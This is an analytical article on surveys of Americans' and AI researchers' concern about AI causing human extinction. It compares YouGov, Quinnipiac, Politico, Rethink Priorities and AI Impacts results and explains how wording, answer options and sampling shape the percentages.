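YouGov kept the wording almost the same in both polls but changed the questions around it. In the first poll, respondents had just read about fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" in a question on the proposed six-month pause. Readers complained that this could have made respondents more likely to say they were worried. A few days later, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end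 humanity. One in ten chose that answer, and YouGov did not ask them how concerned they were. The share who were concerned was again 46% of all respondents.

That is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the changes may have cancelled each other out. Dropping the pause question could have lowered concern, while adding a list of ways people could die could have raised it. By 2026 the question came near the end of a long AI survey, after items on deepfakes, job losses and the military's use of deadly force.

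The second poll of April 2023 also puts the 46% in context, since AI ranked only fifth of the nine causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause at all, even though that includes AI. YouGov took this as a sign that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are worried about it.

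A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the effective altruists' online forum, made a more basic complaint about the wording. People could take "How concerned are you about the possibility" to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think the outcome is, or how bad the outcome would be. On the second reading, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could honestly answer "very concerned". This ambiguity makes any single percentage hard to interpret, but it affects the trend much less because it was present in every poll.

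### Was the dip real?

Each of these polls has a margin of error, so a change between two of them has one too, and it is larger than either. For two simple random samples, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is the share in each poll and *n* the number of people. For the fall from 43% of 1,989 people to 36% of 1,110, this gives 1.96 × √(0.000123 + 0.000208), or about 3.6 points. The fall was 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

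Weighting widens a poll's margin of error. The weights in the 2026 poll of 1,099 people had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809. A common approximation multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + 0.809²), or about 1.29, which raises it from 3.0 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov published. If the weights in the earlier polls were about as uneven, the 7-point fall is still well outside its margin of error of 4.6 points.

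Concern recovered by 9 points from late 2024 to spring 2026, which also exceeds the margin of error of about 5.2 points after weighting. But between April 2023 and spring 2026 it changed by only one point, which is within the margin of about 4. The share who were *very* concerned also changed little, from 19% in the first poll to 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026.

So up to the spring of 2026, Americans' worry about extinction had fallen and come back, but it had not grown. This may be partly because YouGov first asked the question twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, when the danger was unusually prominent in the news. If worry was already at a peak in April 2023, a return to 45% is fairly high. There is no 2022 poll with the same wording to show whether it was.

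### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported a political divide in September 2026 that had not existed in 2023. Over that period, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Worry had risen by 19 points among liberals and had not changed among conservatives. These figures leave out moderates, so they do not give a national figure, but they suggest that it had risen. If liberals made up, say, 30% of adults, their shift alone would add 0.3 × 19, or nearly 6 points, provided that nobody else became less worried.

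It is harder to say when the divide opened, because the spring 2026 poll broke down its results by party and the later one by ideology. In the spring poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The 4-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance, since the sample included only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans. The gap may have widened over the summer, or party labels may have hidden an existing gap, since many Democrats do not call themselves liberal.

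Answers to a related question give some support to the second possibility. In February and March 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 citizens the same thing about "a technology" instead of AI. Overall 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. By the autumn the parties were much further apart on the risks of AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called these risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

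The most plausible explanation for why liberals' views shifted and conservatives' did not is that Donald Trump's administration took over responsibility for controlling AI in January 2025. A person's fear of a dangerous technology depends partly on whether they trust the people who are supposed to control it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report, that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier order. In YouGov's poll on technology, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use it responsibly.

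This explanation fits the direction of the change, but nobody has tested it. One test would be whether concern falls among liberals and rises among conservatives under a Democratic president. The divide is also smaller than it might seem, since more than two in five conservatives say they are concerned about AI ending the human race.

### Young and old, men and women

Age used to divide people on this question more than politics did. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026 the gap had closed, with 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older one concerned. A group of 200 to 300 people has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points after weighting, but chance could not plausibly explain a 30-point gap or its disappearance.

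The fear that young adults expressed in 2023 was probably not very specific to AI. 62% of them were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, compared with 29% of the oldest group, almost exactly the same split as for AI. Young people were also more than twice as likely to think that humanity might well end within ten years (30% to 13%). But young and old were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, which suggests that the older group was not simply calmer about all disasters.

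Men and women were about equally concerned in the spring 2026 poll (45% and 46%), though slightly more women were *very* concerned (20% against 16%). Education also made little difference to overall concern, which was 43% among people with a college degree and 46% among those without one. However, graduates were more likely to be not at all concerned (21% against 13%) and less likely to be unsure (10% against 22%).

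Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to be very concerned (25% and 27%) than white respondents (14%). Each of the two smaller groups had only about 150 people, so these gaps are barely statistically significant. The shares who were either very or somewhat concerned were much closer, at 45% of Black, 47% of Hispanic and 43% of white respondents. A news report could therefore quote the poll accurately and describe the three groups as either alike or sharply different.

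In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Nanji reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI had this concern, 13 points above the average.

Age may partly explain why AI users were more worried than non-users, since young people were the most worried group in 2023 and, in most surveys, the heaviest users. YouGov's published figures do not separate the effects of age and use. In early 2026, people who had ever worked in the technology industry, who presumably know more than most, were about as worried as everyone else: 43% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, against 41% of all respondents. They were also more likely to be unconcerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were unsure.

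Frequent users of AI tend to view it favorably, though they can still worry about what future systems might do. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad.

### Disliking AI without fearing extinction

Young adults also show most clearly that general unease about AI and fear of extinction can move in opposite directions. Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans each year whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who said "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Over the same three years, this age group's concern about extinction fell by 17 points on YouGov's question. The polls used different samples, but the gap between the two trends is too large for sampling error to explain.

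Among adults of all ages, Gallup's trend looks much more like YouGov's. The share who answered "more harm than good" was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. Someone who saw only the national totals might conclude that both surveys measured the same mood.

Young adults seem to have turned against AI because of more immediate worries about jobs and how businesses will use it. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in one year. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Across all ages, 79% expected fewer jobs.

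American workers' worry about their own jobs barely changed over nearly three years in which fear of extinction dropped by 10 points and recovered. YouGov found 35% concerned in July 2023 that AI might cost them their job or some of their hours, and 35% in June 2025. In spring 2026, when the question also mentioned pay, it was 36%. The share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising.

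Worry about AI's effects on society and worry about extinction sometimes rise together. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% to 47% in YouGov's polls, and concern about extinction also rose. By spring 2026, the share expecting negative effects was almost unchanged at 46%.

Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Forty percent expected AI's effect on society over the next twenty years to be negative, and 16% expected it to be positive. Adults under 30 were again the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. About half of adults were using chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed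 the question slightly.

That 63% can't be counted as people who fear for humanity's survival, because someone may want AI to slow down over lost jobs or privacy. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Distrust extends to ordinary uses. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted a human alone.

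YouGov's spring 2026 poll allows the most direct comparison, because it asked about extinction and about 15 other harms on the same scale. The share of people who were *very* concerned was:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
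| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% |
| End of the human race | 18% |

Bias came last of the 15 harms, but twice as many people were very concerned about it as about extinction. This is roughly the order we would expect if people worry most about harms they have already seen. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

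The second row of the table complicates this picture, because most accounts of how AI could cause extinction, from Wiener's lecture onwards, begin with a decline in human oversight. More than half of Americans are very concerned about machines taking over decisions, but fewer than one in five are very concerned about the extinction that specialists fear would follow. Many people may be thinking of more ordinary decisions, such as a computer rejecting a loan application.

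### Is Britain following the same path?

YouGov repeatedly asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 7% picked robots or AI in early 2022, but in 2023 YouGov announced that the share had risen 10 points, to about one in six. The American data don't go back far enough to show a rise this early, since YouGov only began asking Americans its question in April 2023.

In September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too. But worry about AI's impact covers much more than fear of extinction, and the American polls are a good reason not to treat one as a measure of the other.

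The British question also can't be compared directly with the American one. Americans could say they were concerned about every danger on a list, and in April 2023 one in ten did. Britons could choose only three, so more of them may choose AI either because they have become more afraid of it or because they are thinking less about an older danger, such as a pandemic.

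## Why do polls on the same fear give such different percentages?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival. In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

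Other polls make the fear look much rarer. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the magazine The Argument, Jain (2026) reported that only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, found that just 4% of Americans considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction.

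These figures may all be accurate, because no two polls asked the same thing. Quoted words in the table come from the pollsters or from reports of their results.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
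| CBS News | Released September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
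| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | "most likely to cause human extinction? Please select up to three" | 16% picked robots or AI |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% picked AI |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years | 9% and 22% moderately likely or more |

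### Different years, different news

A difference between two rows is not necessarily a question wording effect, meaning a difference caused by how a question is put, because the rows span more than three years and opinion changed in that time. YouGov, for example, found on its tracking question that liberals had become much more worried since 2023. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic also came between The Argument's poll and the three polls of September 2026.

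The news probably explains only a small part of the gap between 27% and 63%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, a change of up to 4 points could be due to chance. The question was about AI's effects in general, so it is only indirect evidence about fear of extinction, but the results don't suggest that a few weeks of alarming news could more than double the share of people who have that fear.

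Comparisons are safer when a pollster asks the same people different questions, or gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups. A few of the polls did this.

### How bad, how likely, or how anxious?

The word "concerned" in YouGov's tracking question can refer to how bad extinction would be or to how worried people are given its likelihood. Rethink Priorities added that some people might take it to mean how anxious they actually feel.

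In April 2023 YouGov asked the same 1,000 people how likely various causes were to end humanity and how concerned they were about each. The shares who answered at least "somewhat" were:

| Possible cause | Likely | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

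Many more people thought an act of God was likely than were concerned about it, so the two questions can measure different things. Perhaps some believers expect the world to end that way and don't dread it. For AI, the two shares almost match, so the ambiguity of "concerned" may not have inflated the total much. That conclusion is tentative, because people who had just called something likely may have felt they ought to say they were concerned about it.

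Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with. Its respondents could be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without expecting it to become a threat, let alone cause extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". That was the answer of 35% of Americans, and another 38% were very concerned.

The answer options also affect the percentages. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. At almost the same time, YouGov asked people to tick all the words on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". Quinnipiac asked everyone how concerned they were, and its 80% includes people who were only somewhat concerned. In YouGov's poll, a mildly uneasy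 person could tick "cautious" without ticking "concerned".

Percentages also depend on whether a poll asks about people's concern for society or for themselves. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. In that study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Of the participants, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

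The participants also rated 16 worries, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. People who were more concerned about one tended to be more concerned about the others, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. So someone's answer about extinction probably reflects their feelings about AI as a whole as well as their view of that danger. Those general feelings can't be the only influence, because young Americans became less worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026 while turning against AI in other ways.

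### "Some risk" is not "likely"

Politico's 63% combines three answers. Seventeen percent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). An editor could therefore have reported the same poll as 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers they counted as worried.

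The headline on Landymore's article overstates even the largest of these numbers. Respondents were judging the size of a risk, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it or expecting it to happen. Even the strongest answer is ambiguous, because Landymore describes the 17% as almost certain that AI "could" wipe everyone out, and a person can believe that and still think it probably won't.

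The Argument asked a stricter question, whether extinction was likely, and 27% said it was. This question misses many people who are seriously worried. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the probability of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so he probably wouldn't call extinction likely and would be counted as unworried.

Even polls that ask whether the outcome is "likely" get different results. The Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% thought the destruction of humanity was likely, while The Argument found 27% about eight months later. A fall in public worry doesn't explain the gap well, because concern on YouGov's tracking question was slightly higher in spring 2026 than it had been the previous summer. Yahoo's sample covered all adults and The Argument's only registered voters, but registered voters would have to differ enormously from other adults to account for 26 points. "Destroy humanity" may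 also sound less final than "extinct", since it could include the ruin of civilisation. To find out how much each difference matters, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half one of the two questions.

### What Rethink Priorities changed

Rethink Priorities set out to repeat parts of YouGov's April 2023 polling with questions that separated how worried people were about an outcome from how likely they thought it was. It recruited people through Prolific, an online platform whose members take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed the attention checks.

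Such volunteers are not a random sample of the country, so Rethink Priorities used a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. Its researchers estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted the answers for each combination of traits and weighted each prediction by the number of American adults with that combination. Like ordinary weighting, this method cannot correct for a trait the model leaves out.

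The researchers asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. This question covered every kind of harm, including extinction, yet only 28% worried at least a fair amount, whereas 46% had said they were concerned when YouGov asked about extinction alone. Many people who say they are concerned when a pollster raises the subject evidently don't think about it much otherwise.

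The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparable figures for other issues. People may worry just as little from day to day about nuclear war, or about most things that don't affect them directly. Worry was also less closely linked to believing AI would cause extinction than to expecting it to do more harm than good, so some of the 28% may have been thinking mainly of their jobs.

The researchers set deadlines when they asked about likelihood. 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. The same people answered both questions on the same scale, so the 13-point difference shows how much a time limit matters. In the YouGov poll, 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, but the question set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

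The answer choices, as well as the deadline, help explain why YouGov's 44% is twice as high as Rethink Priorities' 22%. Rethink Priorities offered the answer "slightly likely" and did not count it towards either of its figures. Someone who thought extinction improbable but possible could choose that answer, but might have told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely".

People might also hide their real opinion if they fear sounding unhinged. To check, the researchers asked respondents to guess what share of the population would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. People may be more honest about what others believe than about an embarrassing belief of their own. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding their fear, but it is equally possible that people overestimate how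 fearful others are, and the researchers could not tell which.

Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, but a Monmouth University poll of 805 people a few months earlier found only 9%. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. It also offered fewer answers between good and harm, and 46% of its respondents chose an equal balance, compared with 19% for Rethink Priorities. People who lean slightly towards optimism don't have to choose the middle when they can answer "somewhat more good".

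But Prolific's members may like technology more than the people Monmouth reached, in which case Rethink Priorities' figures for worry and extinction may also be too low. Rethink Priorities did find that less frequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, though adjusting for internet use barely changed the results.

### Rating one danger or choosing among several

Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%, although 22% of the same people thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within fifty years. The two results are compatible because people could choose only one cause, so someone who considered AI dangerous but nuclear war more dangerous would choose nuclear war.

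In August 2025, YouGov let people choose up to three causes, and 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, and 10% of people answered "don't know", so those who made a choice picked about 2.3 causes each. Allowing a fourth choice might have raised AI's share without anyone becoming more afraid of it.

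Asking people to choose among dangers can even change which party looks more worried about AI. In the August poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. The sample is small, so this gap could be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans named AI. When YouGov asked about AI by itself in spring 2026, however, Democrats were, if anything, slightly more concerned. Climate change probably explains the difference. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on it, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers.

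Naming a specific danger probably raises concern too. In April 2023, 66% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons. In early 2026, YouGov found only 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, even though nuclear weapons are a technology.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, at least 40% of Americans must be concerned about survival without considering autonomous AI the greater danger. Some of them may fear both, but others are probably thinking of a terrorist or a government with an AI-designed weapon. The survival question covers both fears, so 73% is not the share of people who expect machines to take control.

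The same thing happens with questions about policy. In September 2026, Politico asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development and continuing to build more advanced systems, and 48% favoured a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause over continuing at full speed may want something in between.

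### When people don't know

Politico's percentages for the size of the risk add up to 85%, so about 15% of its respondents gave no estimate. The equivalent share for Quinnipiac's survival question was only 2%. Excluding these people, 74% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk (63 ÷ 85), and 74% of Quinnipiac's were concerned (73 ÷ 98). The match is partly luck, since the questions differ, but it shows that a 10-point gap between two headline figures can come entirely from how many people don't answer the question.

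The effect was even larger in questions about whether AI was good or bad overall. Reuters reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, leaving 13% without an opinion. The polls were days apart, too short a time for Americans to have become much more decided. But Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, which they know better, and pollsters also differ in how readily they accept "don't know".

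When a poll asks about a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence, a high share of "don't know" answers is useful information. Pushing people to choose makes the result look firmer, but the poll may then record opinions they formed seconds earlier.

### Famous names and friendly introductions

The pause letter of March 2023 gave pollsters a chance to test whether a question's introduction affects the answers. When YouGov first asked about a six-month pause, its question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, and 69% of respondents were in favour and 13% against.

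About a week later, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of the question. Support for a pause was 57% with no introduction, 61% with the original introduction, and 60% with an added sentence about critics who thought the letter exaggerated the risks. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion firmly. Each version went to about a third of 1,000 people, so a difference of up to about 7 points between two versions could be due to chance, and a real effect of 4 or 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The original wording also got 69% the first time and 61% the second. By then the letter was older news and YouGov had moved the question to after the ones about extinction, so results may not be comparable even when the wording is identical.

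Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Its researchers suggested that the more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but the different sample could too. Zhang and Dafoe detected no effect when they showed people a warning from Stephen Hawking. So the evidence that famous names sway these polls is weaker than critics tend to assume.

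A longer introduction can make people think before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a University of Maryland project, wrote a questionnaire that mentions AI's new "capacities and efficiencies" and the concern that it might cause unintended harm, and explains how AI programs came to learn from examples. This is a good way to find out what people would think about regulation if they knew more, but a bad way to measure how many already fear AI, because most Americans have never had such a briefing.

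### Does it matter who pays?

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, regularly commissions polls. One of its earlier polls found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and that 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These results helped the institute's case, and a sponsor can choose both which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

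But Quinnipiac, a university, got a similar 73% in 2026 with a question that was also easy to agree with, about what AI "could potentially" do. Rethink Priorities, which is close to effective altruism, got the lowest figures of all. If sponsors' opinions determined the results, it should have found more fear than Quinnipiac did. The wording is a better guide to the result than the sponsor is, though a sponsor may choose the wording because of the result it is likely to produce.

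The institute does publish details that help readers judge its work. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, weighted partly by whether people passed attention checks. The margin of error is 4.2 points, about what a simple random sample of 540 people would give, so small differences between groups of voters mean little. The poll also covers only likely voters, not all adults.

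### Salience

None of the percentages so far shows whether the fear affects how people vote. That depends partly on salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. The Argument asked registered voters about both the fear and its salience. Jain reported that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, while only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. One in four voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

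About 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority (27% minus 25%). The other 4% who gave AI priority did not think extinction likely, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs. About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely gave AI priority (2 ÷ 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these shares rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people considered AI a leading issue.

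The headline's explanation, that these voters "don't care", is only one possibility. People could name only two issues, so someone struggling to pay rent might choose the cost of living and healthcare but still care about AI. Others may think extinction is a long way off or that politicians can't prevent it. Some may have called extinction likely without having thought about it before, and so had little fear to act on.

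Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He gave the example of abortion, where ending the constitutional right was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. The poll came before the alarming news of September 2026, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

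### What a good question would ask

A pollster who wanted to know how many people fear extinction from AI would need more than one question. The first should ask people, before any mention of AI, to name in their own words the problems that matter most to them. Answers given after questions about deepfakes and killer robots can't show how much AI was already on people's minds.

The main question should name one outcome, one cause and one deadline. For example, pollsters could ask how likely people think it is that AI systems acting against human wishes will kill all or nearly all people within the next fifty years. A second question should cover a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive, and a third should cover people deliberately using AI to cause mass death. Asking the same questions about nuclear war and pandemics, in random order, would show whether someone is worried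 about AI in particular or about catastrophes in general.

The answer options should distinguish small probabilities, for example "less than 1 in 100", "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10" and "between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2", and should include "don't know". Otherwise a person who shares Hinton's estimate would be grouped with one who finds the whole idea absurd. But Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave percentages that contradicted one another, so it would also help to ask how often people had worried about the danger in the past week, which requires no arithmetic.

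Finally, the pollster should ask a random half of the sample YouGov's old question about concern. This would connect the new results to the series that began in 2023 and show how many of the people who say they are "concerned" also think the chance of extinction is greater than one in a hundred.

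## Do AI researchers worry more than the public?

Surveys of AI researchers often include questions about the probability of a specific outcome, which most public polls leave out. People still cite these surveys to support opposite conclusions. In one survey, about two in five researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another, only 3% named such a catastrophe as their greatest worry.

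### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, which had won one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Unlike Etzioni's 2016 poll, its surveys asked about harm as well as dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the two later rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to half of the researchers who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 they extended the survey to five conferences and a journal and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

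Everyone got a question much like the one Zhang and Dafoe had put to the public. Participants assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, though under a stricter definition, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The results in 2023 were:

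| Outcome | Answers | Median probability | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence is extremely bad in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for it is twice as high. The gap looks large mainly because people answer in round numbers. If 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. A difference of 4 percentage points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

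The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds. But the share who gave it at least a 10% chance, which Piper had reported as 48% in November 2022, fell to 38% in 2023, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers were therefore somewhat less worried about the worst outcome after ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement on extinction than before. They had also become less hopeful since 2016, as the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% that year to 10% in both later rounds.

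In a 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

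These answers are now three years old, and researchers' opinions can change quickly. In 2022 they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a year later they had moved that date to 2047. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, which already looks like a poor forecast.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in late 2025, when it defended its methods in its *FAQ*, it still described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun surveying the same panel of experts repeatedly, which may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

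A more recent survey suggests that researchers have become more cautious. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster progress. These were separate surveys, so the difference between them does not measure a change in researchers' views.

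### Who answers, who pays and who writes the question?

In 2023, 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, and critics suspect that the worried ones were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Its best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm.

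Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 participants and 589 people who had not taken part. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among participants as among non-participants, but their median answer was the same as that of academics. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave a higher median probability of extinction (10%), so their underrepresentation would make the survey slightly understate concern.

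These checks make it hard to believe that a few activists produced the 5% median, but they can't show what the people who didn't respond think. The 47% of respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance make up only about 7% of the people contacted. The true share is probably well above that minimum, but it could be below 47% if the people who ignored the invitation were less worried for some reason that nobody measured.

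The paper reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% figure needs particular caution because the paper also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, and if 71% of them had answered above 10%, their median would be above 10% too. On the direct questions about extinction the gap is smaller, with medians of 9% and 5%. Grace and colleagues add that people may think about the subject because they are already worried.

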